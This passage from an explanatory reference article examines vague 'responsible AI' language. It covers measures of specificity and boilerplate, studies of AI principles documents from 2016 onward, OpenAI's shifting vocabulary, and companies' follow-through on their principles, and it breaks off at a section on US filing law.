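# Generic responsibility language in writing about AI: how it spread and what it signals

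## What generic responsibility language is and how it is measured

Generic responsibility language is a family of statements about artificial intelligence (AI) in which an author declares good intentions so broadly that almost any other author could sign them. It appears on company websites, in annual reports, in research papers, in news stories and in articles written to rank well in search engines. Its usual words are "responsible", "ethical", "trustworthy" and "human-centred". Three invented sentences give the flavour:

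- We are committed to developing AI responsibly and ethically.
- AI should empower people, not replace them.
- As AI grows more powerful, we must make sure that it benefits all of humanity.

A sentence counts as generic responsibility language if it meets two conditions. First, almost any author could have written it, so a bank, a chip maker and a chatbot start-up could use the same sentence without readers noticing. Second, no observable event would show that the author had broken the commitment. For example, if the company behind the opening sentence released a chatbot that gave dangerous medical advice, it could still say that it had developed the chatbot responsibly and that mistakes happen. That answer would be consistent with the sentence.

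A sentence must meet both conditions to count as generic responsibility language. "We obey the law in every country where we operate" would suit any company, but it doesn't count because a court verdict could show it to be false. "The spirit of our founder, Maria Lund, guides our work on AI" doesn't count either, because it suits only one company, even though no verdict could disprove it. The label doesn't imply bad faith, since an author can write a generic sentence, mean it, and act on it.

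### Value statements, warnings and commitments

Generic responsibility language appears alongside value statements, warnings and commitments. A value statement says what its author thinks is good ("We believe AI should be fair"). A warning, or disclaimer, describes what might go wrong ("Our AI tools may produce inaccurate or biased results"). A commitment binds a named actor to an action that outsiders could check ("By 31 March 2027 an outside auditor will test Model X and publish the results"). Authors write value statements to show character, warnings to lower expectations or limit their liability, and commitments so that others can hold them accountable.

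The easiest way to tell the value statement, the warning and the commitment apart is to ask what would make each one false. The value statement is false only if the author doesn't mean it. Almost nothing would make the warning false, because "may" allows for the bad result never happening. The commitment is false if 1 April 2027 arrives and nobody has published any results.

In what follows, "commitment" always means a promise that can be checked, whatever verb the author chose. The phrase "we are committed to" usually introduces a value rather than a commitment in this sense. Warnings are not generic responsibility language because they express no ethical intent, though they can be just as repetitive, as the AI warnings in company filings are. Many sentences mix these categories. For example, "Because AI can cause harm, safety is our highest priority" is half warning and half value statement,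 with no commitment.

### Names for the documents and the accusations

An AI principles document is a published list of values, such as fairness or transparency, that an organisation says should guide AI. A frontier safety framework is a developer's published set of rules for testing its most capable models and for responding if they cross a danger threshold. A risk factor is an entry in the part of a US company's annual report (the Form 10-K) that lists significant risks to the business. An impact statement is a passage in a research paper on the possible social consequences of the work. People use language models, the text-generating AI systems behind chatbots, both to write such documents and to measure them.

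Boilerplate is wording repeated with little change across documents by different authors. It overlaps only partly with generic responsibility language. Some boilerplate, such as a copyright notice, has no ethical content, and a newly worded platitude about humane technology is generic but isn't boilerplate until others copy it.

Critics use the term "ethics washing" for putting on an appearance of ethical conduct to protect a reputation or avoid regulation. The Carnegie Council, an ethics institute in New York, emphasizes image, describing the practice as "feigning ethical consideration". In *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, the legal scholar Bietti (2020) ties it to politics, saying that companies point to their ethics work to argue for self-regulation. The term has spread well beyond specialists, and in *Ethics-washing and Us-washing*, the Oxford philosopher Harcourt (2026) assumes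 that most people now know it.

The similar-sounding term "AI washing" has a different meaning. It refers to misleading claims about how much, or how well, a company uses AI. In March 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, penalised two firms for such claims. Journalists in 2026 have also applied the term to employers who blame layoffs on AI when the cuts have other causes. A regulator can investigate whether a firm's product uses AI and punish a false claim, but there is much less to investigate in a statement like "We develop AI ethically".

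Decoupling is a gap between an organisation's formal policies and what it does, as when a company opens an ethics office but gives it no say over products. Biddle, Nelson and Olugbade argue in *How Can We Know if You are Serious?* that the sign to look for is power, and that an ethics office with power is not merely symbolic. Both decoupling and ethics washing concern a company's conduct, and ethics washing also concerns its motives. Generic responsibility language is a property of the text alone, and even a careful company can write vaguely. A cynical company can also write precisely about an ethics office that nobody listens to. The tests and measures below use only the text, so they cannot show that a company is ethics washing.

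### A five-part test

A reader can score a sentence out of five, giving one point each for a named actor, an observable action, a threshold or quantity, a date, and a consequence for failure. The following two invented sentences show how the scoring works.

| Part | "We are committed to developing AI responsibly and ethically" | "By 31 March 2027 an outside auditor will test Model X and publish the results" |
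|---|---|---|
| Named actor | Yes: "we", the company | Yes: an outside auditor |
| Observable action | No | Yes: test and publish |
| Threshold or quantity | No | No |
| Date | No | Yes: 31 March 2027 |
| Consequence for failure | No | No |
| Score | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

The five-part test was devised for this reference, and nobody has checked it against the judgements of courts, regulators or ordinary readers. Its parts are weighted equally for convenience. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) recommends something similar. It examines the promises that leading AI companies made to the US government, finds some of them vague in intent, and recommends that commitments state specific goals and what would count as sufficient evidence of completion. The goals correspond roughly to the test's action and threshold, and the evidence of completion is what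 makes an action observable.

The scoring is lenient in places. A stricter marker would require the auditing firm's name instead of accepting "an outside auditor", because a company that chooses its auditor in private can choose one that will go easy on it. The two missing points matter more. As written, the company would keep its word even if the auditor published a very bad result on 30 March. Adding one sentence would fix that and raise the score to five: "If Model X fails more than 2% of the tests, the company will withdraw it from sale within seven days."

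The score is best read as a measure of how checkable a promise is, and the content has to be judged separately. Even five points show only that outsiders could catch a failure, and changing 2% to 90% would leave the score at five. The test can also score a checkable promise too low. "We publish our test results before every release" loses the point for a date, although anyone can check it on the day of a release.

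### Counting specific items

The five-part test needs a human reader, so researchers who want to compare thousands of documents use software to count features of the text. Accounting scholars built several of these tools because annual reports are numerous and fairly standardized.

Hope, Hu and Lu (2016), in *The benefits of specific risk-factor disclosures*, wanted to know whether investors gain from more detailed risk factors, and for that they needed a number for detail. They used this one:

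specificity = number of specific items ÷ total number of words

A program called a named-entity recogniser identifies seven kinds of specific item: names of people, locations and organisations, percentages, sums of money, times, and dates. In the researchers' example, "Our China business heavily relies on Microsoft for supply" has two specific items in nine words, or 0.22 per word, while "One of our geographic segments relies heavily on one supplier" has none in ten.

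They also checked the program against human judgment by asking accounting students to rate how specific 95 risk sections were. The sections ran from 1,200 to 2,000 words and were spread evenly across the program's ranking. Across the 94 responses, the students' ratings and the program's scores correlated at 0.51. That is respectable for such a crude count, but it accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in the ratings. The program is therefore reasonably good at identifying which group of documents is vaguer, but its score for any single document is not very reliable.

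For the invented pair the arithmetic is short. "We are committed to developing AI responsibly and ethically" has no specific items in nine words, so it scores 0/9, which is zero. The auditor sentence has fifteen words and two specific items, the date and "Model X", so it scores 2/15, or about 0.13. (The date counts once, although it takes up three words.)

That second figure depends on counting product names, which are not among the seven kinds of item. On a strict reading, only the date counts and the score falls to 1/15, about 0.07. The details that matter most in an AI safety document are often the name of a model, the name of a test, the number of trials or the amount of computing power. The list leaves out all of these, so "We will run 500 tests" scores zero. Anyone who uses the measure on AI documents should probably lengthen the list, and should report having done so.

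A more serious problem is that the program counts specific details even when they are trivial. Take another invented sentence: "On 3 March 2026 in Paris, Ann Lee told Acme staff that AI must be responsible." It has a date, a place, a person and an organisation in sixteen words, so it scores 0.25, nearly twice the auditor sentence's score on the generous count, yet it commits nobody to anything. Press releases are full of such sentences.

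### Counting repeated phrases

Boilerplate requires a different count, one that compares many documents to find repeated wording. In *Textual analysis and international financial reporting*, Lang and Stice-Lawrence (2015) compared English-language annual reports from more than 15,000 companies in 42 countries outside the United States, covering 1998 to 2011. They counted four-word sequences within sentences, which they found worked better than three-word sequences on documents with so many stock legal phrases.

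The procedure goes roughly like this. The software counts how many of a country's reports contain each four-word phrase. It flags every sentence containing a phrase that occurs in at least 60% of them. Then it releases sentences whose common phrases are too common, meaning that they occur in more than 80% of the country's reports or in at least 75% of the whole collection. Lang and Stice-Lawrence had looked at those phrases and found mostly ordinary English ("as a result of"), wording that regulators require, and text from the auditor's letter. The sentences still flagged at the end give the measure:

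boilerplate = words in flagged sentences ÷ total words × 100%

In an earlier draft of the paper, Lang and Stice-Lawrence (2014) reported an average of about 7% of words, and the middle half of the reports fell between roughly 4% and 10%. A low figure is not surprising, because much of an annual report is specific to its company. A web page listing AI values might well score far higher.

Because of the upper cut-off, a phrase can become too common to count as boilerplate. Suppose a collection contains 100 company pages about responsible AI, and "we are committed to" is the only common phrase in the invented sentence. If the phrase appears on 70 of the pages, the software flags the sentence and counts all nine words as boilerplate. If it appears on 90, the software treats the phrase as ordinary English and counts none of the sentence. The rule makes sense for annual reports, where near-universal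 wording usually comes from the law, but in a collection of values pages it would exclude some of the best examples of generic language.

The measure can also produce the opposite error. Every chatbot company should tell its users to call the emergency services in a crisis and not to rely on the chatbot, and there are only so many clear ways to write that. If they all did, the sentence would count against each of them. Wording sometimes spreads because it is right, and counting repetitions doesn't distinguish this from laziness.

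### Comparing whole documents

Cosine similarity drops phrases altogether and compares two documents by their vocabulary. The software turns each document into a list of word counts, one number for each word. It treats the two lists as arrows in a space with as many dimensions as there are words, and takes the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity of A and B = (A · B) ÷ (|A| × |B|)

A · B is the sum, over all words, of the count in A times the count in B. |A| is the length of the arrow, the square root of the sum of the squared counts. Two documents that use the same words in the same proportions score 1, and two with no words in common score 0. Because the formula divides by |A| and |B|, a long document and a short one can still score high.

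The two invented sentences share only the word "and", so the numerator is 1. The denominator is √9 × √15, which makes the similarity about 0.09. Researchers usually delete such filler words first, which reduces the similarity to zero. The opening sentence shares seven of its nine words with "We are committed to building AI safely and responsibly", which also has nine, so their similarity is 7/9, or about 0.78. Without filler words, it is 3/5.

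The measure ignores word order and meaning. "We are not committed to developing AI responsibly and ethically" has a similarity of 0.95 to the same sentence without "not". Many standard lists of filler words include "not", and if those words are removed first, the two sentences become identical. Two frameworks could also score as nearly the same when one requires a developer to halt training at some threshold and the other only permits it.

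A high similarity score can also be interpreted in different ways. Lang and Stice-Lawrence measured how similar each annual report was to those of up to 30 companies of similar size in the same industry and year, and took the median. They called the result comparability and considered it desirable, reasoning that investors can more easily compare two companies that describe similar business in similar words. They also quote the US accounting standards board's caution that making unlike things look alike does not improve comparability. Someone studying AI ethics pages would read the same high score as a sign of copying. Deciding which reading is right requires separate evidence of whether the companies behave alike.

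The evidence suggests that vagueness, boilerplate and similarity are different qualities, so a study that measures only one and calls it "boilerplate" leaves the others largely unknown. *Are Lengthy and Boilerplate Risk Factor Disclosures Inadequate?* (2018), a draft study of US company filings, compared a specificity count like that of Hope and colleagues with a repeated-phrase count adapted from Lang and Stice-Lawrence. The correlation between non-specific and standardised wording was only 22%. In the 2014 draft by Lang and Stice-Lawrence, boilerplate correlated at 0.12 with similarity to foreign peers and at −0.14 with similarity to American ones, both close to zero. The measures can still move together over long periods. *The evolution of 10-K textual disclosure* (Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence, 2017) found that US annual reports became more boilerplate and less specific between 1996 and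 2013.

### Letting language models do the reading

Counting is limited as a method, and researchers have begun using language models to read the texts. One approach is to train a model to classify paragraphs. In *Discourse vs emissions*, Hassani, Bahini and Mushtaq (2025) applied four such classifiers to the climate passages in reports by 828 US-listed companies. One classifier labels paragraphs by whether they express a commitment, and another by whether they are specific or general. Separate labels are useful because a statement like "we are committed to a greener future" can be classed as both a commitment and general. The researchers found that larger and higher-emitting firms disclosed more commitments and actions, but that these did not consistently correspond to numerical targets.

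Using this design for AI pages would require new classifiers, because the existing ones were trained on climate text. The cutoff for labeling whole reports would also need care. Hassani and colleagues label a report "specific" when more than 40% of its relevant paragraphs are specific, so reports at 39% and 41% get different labels.

Bold language may reflect a bold style or strong results, and none of the measures so far can tell which from the text alone. *Counterfactual LLM-based Framework for Measuring Rhetorical Style* (Qiu, Chen and Li, 2025) addresses this problem by holding the content constant and varying the style. It uses 8,485 papers submitted between 2017 and 2025 to the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main machine-learning conferences.

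For each paper, a language model extracted the methods, experiments and results and discarded the surrounding narrative. A model then used this material to write 30 new abstracts, each in the style of a different persona. Some personas were types, such as an overly cautious statistician or a sleep-deprived doctoral student, and others were imitations of well-known researchers. Another model compared two abstracts of the same paper and picked the one with the stronger and more over-hyped claim.

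To turn these verdicts into a scale, Qiu and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians also use to rank players from the results of their matches. Each persona gets a strength, and the chance that a persona with strength a beats one with strength b is

a ÷ (a + b)

The score is the logarithm of the strength. A gap of one unit means the stronger style wins about 73% of the time. After 8,700 comparisons had set the personas' positions on this scale, the judge compared each paper's real abstract with its 30 rewritten versions, making about 254,550 comparisons. The wins and losses determined the real abstract's position on the same scale.

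The scale seems to measure something people also perceive. Forty-two participants with computer science degrees judged 69 of the pairs, and the majority agreed with the model in 88.4% of them. Scoring everything once with each half of a random split of the personas gave two rankings that correlated at 0.89. Asking a model directly to rate overclaiming from 1 to 10 worked much worse, because most papers got a 2 or a 3.

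The rhetorical strength of real abstracts ranged from −4.74 to 4.53. It had almost no correlation with peer reviewers' scores (−0.015), but among papers from the same year and subfield with similar review scores, one extra unit of rhetorical strength was associated with about 24 more citations. One extra point from reviewers was associated with about 89 more. Average rhetorical strength fell slightly between 2018 and 2022, then rose sharply after 2023.

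Qiu and colleagues attribute most of that rise to authors writing with language models. They sorted the 2024 and 2025 abstracts into ten groups by rhetorical strength and estimated the share of machine-written text in each. The share rose from 9.0% in the mildest group to 20.9% in the boldest. The same method gave estimates near zero for every group of abstracts from before 2024, so the pattern is not simply the result of misclassifying bold human prose. This is good evidence of a link, but the paper's phrase "largely driven" is harder to support, because by the same estimate nearly four fifths of the text in the boldest group was not machine-written.

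The study measures how strongly authors state their claims, not their use of responsibility language, but two of its results are relevant. The persona with the highest score, 3.1, was told to sound "human-centered, optimistic, and ethically aware" and to highlight how the work contributes to society. Another persona, told to set out limitations, failure modes and ethical boundaries, scored −1.2. Whether ethical vocabulary goes with strong or weak claims apparently depends on whether the author is celebrating the work or listing what could go wrong. This is only suggestive, since each set of instructions changed several things at once and both personas imitated real people.

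In principle, the same design could measure responsibility language directly. A researcher would take a fixed set of facts about a company's safety work, have models describe them in thirty styles, and see where the company's own page falls among the results. This is difficult because a company's page on responsible AI often lacks the kind of detail that a research paper gives about its methods and results. Where the company's conduct isn't public, the researcher has no facts to give the models.

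## How AI principles documents settled on a shared vocabulary

AI principles documents use the same stock words as generic responsibility language, such as "responsible" and "trustworthy". Organisations published few of these documents before 2016 and several hundred afterwards. By 2019 companies, governments and campaign groups were listing nearly the same handful of values, though they often meant different things by them.

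### The documents from 2016 to 2019

In 2016 a group of large technology companies, including Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft, formed the Partnership on AI to develop shared good practice. Its principles cover fairness, transparency, safety, privacy and accountability, the five themes that dominate later documents, as de Laat showed in *Companies Committed to Responsible AI* (2021). Any organisation could join if it declared that it would "endeavor to uphold" the Partnership's tenets, a promise it could keep by trying, even if it failed to uphold them.

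In early 2017 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published the Asilomar principles, named after the conference centre in California where AI researchers and others had discussed them. They covered concerns like fairness, but also the dangers of AI far more capable than people. Most later authors left those dangers out or mentioned them only to call them remote.

Companies started publishing principles in earnest in early 2018. Microsoft listed fairness, inclusiveness, reliability, safety, transparency, privacy, security and accountability. Google followed in mid-2018 with a similar list but, unusually, also named uses it would not pursue, including AI that injures people and AI for illegitimate surveillance. These exclusions were the closest Google's text came to a commitment in the sense used here, and Google dropped them in 2025.

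Governments and international bodies followed in 2019. In 2018 the European Commission had appointed a group of 52 experts, 12 of them from companies, and the next spring the group published guidelines for "trustworthy AI" with seven requirements. Five of the seven match the five company themes one to one. According to the guidelines, the members supported the overall framework but did "not necessarily agree with every single statement". In May the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, adopted its own recommendation on AI, which included the heading "human-centred values".

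### Why the lists came out alike

Organisations in the same field tend to become more alike, even when copying doesn't improve their work. The sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell called this institutional isomorphism in 1983 and described three pressures behind it. Professionals with similar training carry the same ideas from one employer to the next (normative pressure). Organisations that are unsure what to do copy others they respect (mimetic pressure). Governments, big customers and others with power over an organisation push it towards an accepted form (coercive pressure). There is some evidence of each in AI principles, but it's uneven.

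Shared membership is the easiest route to document. De Laat found 19 AI companies that had published their own principles. Twelve of them had also joined the Partnership on AI, so they had endorsed at least two lists of principles. The European expert group brought company staff together with academics and campaigners, and its members could also have carried phrases from one document to the next.

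Public consultation might also have made the lists more alike, but mostly outside the private sector. *AI Ethics in the Public, Private, and NGO Sectors* (Schiff, Borenstein and colleagues, 2021) scored 112 documents on how many people took part in writing them. About half of the government documents came from highly participatory processes, with workshops, public comment periods or several drafts. About three quarters of the company documents came from a single organisation or a small committee. The scores rely on what each document discloses about how it was written, so some companies may have consulted more widely than their scores suggest. If companies did rarely consult widely, they must have arrived at the common list some other way.

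The best evidence of imitation comes from governments. *Global AI Ethics Documents*, a later chapter by Schiff, Laas and colleagues (2022), reports that Australia, India, Mexico, New Zealand and Tunisia all refer to other governments' documents and present their own as a way to join an established group. The Mexican authors were proud to be the first in Latin America "to join this elite club". A government that wants to join has a reason to use the group's vocabulary, since an unusual list of values would make it look like an outsider. Imitation also crossed sectors. Microsoft proposed appointing "Responsible AI Champions" among its staff, and the US Defense Department's AI centre took up the idea.

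There is less evidence of outside pressure on companies. Schiff, Borenstein and colleagues read the company documents as addressed largely to outsiders, "especially prospective customers". That would explain a shared vocabulary, because a buyer comparing suppliers will notice if one doesn't mention privacy. But this is an interpretation of the texts, and interviews with buyers or sales staff would test it better. Some companies also wrote with regulators in mind. In a 2018 book on AI, Microsoft argued that the technology had to mature before anyone could write rules for it, and predicted a wait of "more than a couple of years" but almost certainly less than two decades.

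The shared vocabulary may also have arisen because everyone was looking at the same problems. Machine-learning systems reproduce bias in their data, and their outputs are hard to explain, so a bank and a ministry could each list fairness and transparency without having read the other's principles. They could also have drawn on the same older sources. The chapter by Schiff and colleagues describes a study in which Luciano Floridi and Josh Cowls sorted 47 AI principles from six prominent documents. All 47 fit under the four traditional principles of medical ethics (doing good, avoiding harm, autonomy and justice) plus one new principle, that people should be able to understand the system.

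If the similarities between AI principles documents came from copying rather than parallel invention, the documents should share odd phrases as well as values. Counting repeated phrases, as accountants do with annual reports, could help find them. The large analyses of AI principles count themes, words and, in two cases, common phrases, but none traces unusual wording from one document to another. They therefore show that the lists are alike but provide little evidence of why.

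### What the large counts found

The best-known analysis is by Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. They searched for ethical guidelines on AI and found 84 documents, 88% of them published after 2016. Companies had written 19 and government agencies 18, with the rest from universities, non-profits, professional societies, a trade union federation and others. The researchers labelled the values in each text and grouped the labels into eleven themes. Five themes appeared in more than half of the documents, and no theme appeared in all of them.

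In *Principled Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Jessica Fjeld and colleagues at Harvard sorted the contents of a smaller set of 36 prominent documents into eight themes. Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues reproduce the Fjeld team's percentages in *Worldwide AI Ethics* (2024). The table shows both counts alongside de Laat's 19 companies.

| Theme | 84 documents of all kinds | 36 prominent documents | 19 AI companies |
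|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 81% | 100% | 100% |
| Transparency | 87% | 94% | 95% |
| Safety, or avoiding harm | 71% | 81% | 89% |
| Responsibility or accountability | 71% | 97% | 68% |
| Privacy | 56% | 97% | 68% |

The agreement is real, but the percentages are less reliable than they look. Privacy comes last in Jobin and colleagues' set of 84 documents and near the top in the Harvard group's set of 36, probably because the Harvard group picked famous documents while Jobin and colleagues also included narrower ones. Some organisations also count more than once among the 84. IBM, Intel and Microsoft each have two documents, the AI Now Institute in New York has three, and the engineers' association IEEE has both a draft and a later edition of the same text.

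A more basic problem is that broad themes make consensus easier to find. Jobin and colleagues' fairness theme includes bias, equality, diversity, accessibility, and the right to challenge a decision. Suppose one author wants chatbots to work for blind users and another wants people to be able to appeal when a bank's software refuses them a loan. Both documents count towards the 81%, though they may have nothing in common.

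Schiff, Borenstein and colleagues looked for differences instead. From 224 candidates, they kept 112 documents from 25 countries, all published between January 2016 and July 2019: 54 from the public sector, 26 from companies and 32 from non-governmental organisations (NGOs), which they took to include universities. They scored each document on 25 narrower topics, giving 0 if it left the topic out, 1 for a passing mention and 2 for a substantive treatment. Two people scored every document separately, then spent more than 40 hours settling their disagreements in discussion.

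Social responsibility, transparency, bias and fairness, privacy, and safety ranked highest overall, but the sectors differed on other topics. Government documents covered 16.6 of the 25 topics on average, NGO documents 15.5 and company documents 12. Governments wrote more about unemployment and economic growth, and NGOs more about accountability and misuse. Companies concentrated on problems that engineers can claim to fix, such as biased algorithms. More than half of the government documents discussed in detail how a particular law applied to AI, compared with about a third of NGO documents and a fifth of company documents.

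Some of this gap is due to length. Company documents averaged 14 pages, compared with 39 for governments and 46 for NGOs, so they had less room to cover topics or law. For the topics each document did mention, the average depth was about the same in all three sectors, between 1.5 and 1.63 out of 2.

Their depth score can't detect generic language, though. To avoid penalising short codes, the scorers gave a single sentence full marks if it was its own principle and clearly expressed the topic. "Our AI will be fair to everyone" could therefore earn a 2 in a one-page code. The researchers also considered scoring extra categories, such as whether each organisation proposed any way to monitor its own compliance. They dropped some of these because the material was largely absent or too hard to score reliably, which they call "arguably a finding in itself".

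Corrêa and colleagues reviewed a larger set of 200 documents from 37 countries. Ten researchers split up the documents, recorded the values in each and paraphrased the definitions. One team member then reviewed all 200 again to make the labelling consistent. The team sorted the principles into 17 groups. Transparency and security were again among the most common, according to Nanowerk's *Researchers measure global consensus over the ethical use of AI*. The researchers judged most of the documents "superficial and generic" on practical application. Even with the wider search, South America, Africa and Oceania together still supplied less than 4.5% of the documents. No individual author is named in 132 of the 200, so it would be difficult to find out how many were written by the same people.

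*Mapping AI Ethics*, by Gornet, Delarue and colleagues, analyzes the largest of the five collections, 436 documents selected from 730 candidates. The researchers used software to split the texts into short segments and group words that appeared alongside the same other words. Of the six resulting groups, two were technical, two concerned law and policy, one concerned business and innovation, and one was so general that the researchers called it generic.

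They then repeated the exercise on only those documents that used words from a given theme. If mainly engineers use a word, this filter should shrink or remove the legal and business groups. Filtering for "XAI", the engineers' abbreviation for explainable AI, produced a highly technical map with little regulation in it. Filtering for "transparency" or "trust" changed nothing. The researchers conclude that people now use "transparency" indiscriminately in technical, regulatory and business documents. This is close to a statistical version of the first condition for generic responsibility language, that almost any author could have written the sentence.

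Gornet and colleagues borrowed their search words from Jobin and colleagues, whose list for transparency includes ordinary words like "showing" and "communication". A human reader can ignore these words when they have nothing to do with openness, but a program counts them anyway. Some of the apparent spread of transparency is therefore probably just ordinary use of common words. The result for "trust" is less affected because its only search word was "trust" itself.

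### What "transparency" can mean

Jobin and colleagues went back through the 73 documents that call for transparency and asked what the authors wanted people to disclose. The answers included:

- the fact that someone is using AI at all
- the source code
- how the system uses data
- the evidence for using AI in the first place
- the system's limitations
- who is responsible for it
- how much money has gone into it
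- its possible effects

An organisation could do any one of these and none of the others. A lender that publishes its source code but never tells applicants that software made the decision would meet one definition of transparency and fail another. The researchers also found that data protection offices and non-profits were the main advocates of audits, in which an outsider inspects the system, while companies mostly proposed technical solutions. Both groups could endorse a statement in favour of transparency, even though only an audit gives someone outside the company the power to find fault.

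"Responsible" is even less clearly defined. Jobin and colleagues note that authors refer widely to "responsible AI" but rarely define responsibility. When they do name someone as responsible, it may be the developers, the designers, "institutions" or the whole industry, so even the named actor in the five-part test is missing or in dispute. "Human-centred" is vaguer still. Corrêa and colleagues describe it as a catch-all that authors often define as a collection of things humans value, such as freedom, privacy and non-discrimination. It therefore adds nothing to a list that already includes those values.

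The same term sometimes has nearly opposite meanings in different documents. Corrêa and colleagues take an example from the Harvard study, involving two 2018 documents that both count as discussing privacy. A Chinese white paper on AI standards mentions that AI can be used to obtain more information about people than they have agreed to give. An Indian government discussion paper argues that the public must become much more aware of data collection so that people can give real consent.

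The words may have caught on because they are vague, but nobody has tested this, for example by checking whether groups with more members write vaguer principles. A precise definition could have driven some signatories away, and the European experts endorsed a framework without endorsing every statement in it. However, the government documents, which had the most participants, were also the most likely to discuss specific laws.

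### OpenAI's choice of words

The shared vocabulary changes over time, and individual companies choose from it. In *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026) searched 424 articles from OpenAI's website, covering the period from the company's founding in December 2015 to July 2025, for "ethics" and related words. Only 16 articles (3.8%) contained any such word, and 11 of those contained just one instance. The article with the most instances announced the hiring of a compliance officer whose previous job title at Uber included "ethics".

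OpenAI did use the words "safe" and "risk". Mentions of "safe" and "safety" rose from 64 in 2022 to 384 in 2023 and 687 in 2024, while mentions of "risk" rose from 45 to 203 to 386. "Responsible" rose from 5 mentions in 2022 to 50 in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT came out. Ethics words were more common in the company's research papers, which have an academic audience, and appeared in 31 of 180 (about 17%). Two of the three papers that used them most had co-authors from outside the company.

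Wilfley and colleagues describe OpenAI as increasingly omitting the vocabulary of ethics and find "significant ethics washing". The counts don't fully support these claims. The word "ethics" was never common on the company's website, so OpenAI had little to omit. It didn't appear from 2015 to 2018, and it peaked at seven mentions in 2024. The amount of talk about safety did change, but part of that change must reflect how much OpenAI published, because the yearly figures are raw totals that haven't been divided by the number of words published that year. Raw counts can also combine different meanings of a word. Mentions of "policy" peaked in 2017 because in reinforcement learning, a method of training AI by reward, a policy is the rule by which the system picks its next action.

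Replacing "ethics" with "safety" doesn't necessarily make the language vaguer. Early documents used phrases like "people safety", but later ones included "safety bounty", "safety incident" and "safety testing", which name activities an outsider could ask about. "We test for safety" is still generic unless it specifies a test, a threshold and a date, but it's easier to turn into a commitment than "we uphold the highest ethical standards". Wilfley and colleagues make the better point that people rarely count job losses or unequal access as "safety" issues, so a company that talks mainly about safety can neglect them without seeming to neglect its responsibilities.

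### Whether principles can guide conduct

In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019), Brent Mittelstadt, a philosopher at Oxford, compared AI with medicine, which also relies on a few broad principles. Mittelstadt argued that the principles work in medicine because of what surrounds them, and that AI development lacks four of those supports. The chapter by Schiff and colleagues lists them:

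- common aims, and a duty to put the interests of the people served first
- a professional history with established norms
- proven methods for turning principles into practice
- legal and professional accountability

Doctors who read "do no harm" know whose harm is meant, have trained on hundreds of cases, and can lose the right to practise, while engineers who read "our AI will be fair" work for employers with their own interests and have no licence that can be revoked.

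Luke Munn was blunter in *The Uselessness of AI Ethics* (2022), calling AI principles meaningless, because people dispute what the principles require; isolated, because the industry and the universities that supply its staff mostly ignore ethics; and toothless, because breaking the principles has no consequences. Toothlessness corresponds to the last part of the five-part test. The range of meanings that Jobin and colleagues found for "transparency" is good evidence that the principles are meaningless, if "meaningless" is read as "underspecified".

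Schiff and colleagues also describe a relevant experiment by McNamara and colleagues (2018), who gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers eleven work scenarios that called for ethical decisions. Only some participants first received the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional society for computer scientists. The code made no statistically significant difference to their decisions. This is discouraging, particularly because a professional code tends to be more detailed than a company's list of values. But the experiment only tested the effect of giving people the code once. It did not test what happens when a manager has to sign off each product against the code, which is the sort of support Mittelstadt thinks is missing.

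The reply to Mittelstadt and Munn is that shared words have to come first, because lawmakers and standards bodies can't write a rule on explanations until enough people agree that explanations matter. Gornet and colleagues note that many people see the charters as a stepping stone towards regulation, and some of the principles did later become law, especially in Europe. The Harvard researchers take a middle position, saying that principles alone are only "gently persuasive" and need a system of governance around them.

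The reply is reasonable as history, and Mittelstadt concedes most of it in his title, where he objects only to principles *alone*. It's weaker as a defence of publishing yet another document. Once everyone has agreed that AI should be transparent, another organisation saying so doesn't make an audit more likely. It would be more useful to specify which kind of transparency, for whom and by when, but few authors did. The ethicist Thilo Hagendorff reviewed 21 guidelines and found, according to a summary by Corrêa and colleagues, that only 9% proposed technical ways to put their principles into effect.

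### What companies did next

De Laat searched the web for what 24 companies had done by early 2021 to act on their AI principles. The companies all built their own AI and had committed themselves to principles, either by publishing a list or by joining the Partnership on AI.

De Laat found no concrete steps in AI governance at 14 of the 24 companies. Two others had tried to make their development teams more diverse. The remaining eight had set up an ethics committee or review board, and three of those, SAP, Salesforce and DeepMind, had also appointed a panel of outside advisers. Google, Microsoft and IBM had no such panel (Google had announced one in 2019 and quickly abandoned it).

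The results for training and software were slightly better. Half of the companies had produced some training or software, and Google, Microsoft and IBM had produced a great deal. IBM released free software with about ten techniques for reducing bias in a model. Google's staff proposed "model cards", short documents that report how well a model performs, including for different groups of people, and Microsoft's staff proposed something similar for datasets. De Laat concludes that the charge of mere ethics washing doesn't hold for these three companies.

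IBM and Deutsche Telekom both published principles that covered all five common themes. IBM went on to build toolkits for fairness, explanation and security, while de Laat found nothing for Deutsche Telekom. The German company may have done more than it published, or published it in German, since de Laat searched only in English. Still, a reader could not have predicted this difference from the two lists of principles alone.

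It's also unclear how much the principles influenced what the three leaders did. Their research output on bias, explanation and security had been growing since about 2016, before most companies published any principles. The principles may have helped the researchers win budgets and attention, or the same worries may have led to both the principles and the research.

De Laat couldn't tell whether principles ever stopped a company from doing something it wanted to do, because the companies published their rules and procedures but not the results. The study does record one cancelled project. In 2018 Google gave up Maven, a contract to help the Pentagon analyse drone footage, after thousands of its employees protested.

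## Why company filings repeat the same AI warnings

A company decides for itself whether to publish AI principles and what to put in them. It has less freedom in its annual report. US public companies must file a Form 10-K with the SEC every year, and Item 1A of the form is where they list their risk factors. A false or incomplete filing can lead to SEC penalties, shareholder lawsuits or even criminal charges, as Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025) explain in *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*

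According to Ragan's *More companies see new risks to reputation from AI*, companies must disclose only the risks that reasonable investors would consider important when they invest or vote. Lawyers call such risks "material". If a company's chatbot misleads people, the harm to them belongs in Item 1A only if it could also hurt the company, for example through lawsuits.

A typical AI warning resembles this invented example: "Our use of AI may produce inaccurate or biased results, which could harm our reputation and expose us to liability." Such warnings express no ethical intent, but the legal rules that reward companies for publishing them also make vague ethical statements safe and checkable ones risky.

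### How US law treats warnings, values and facts

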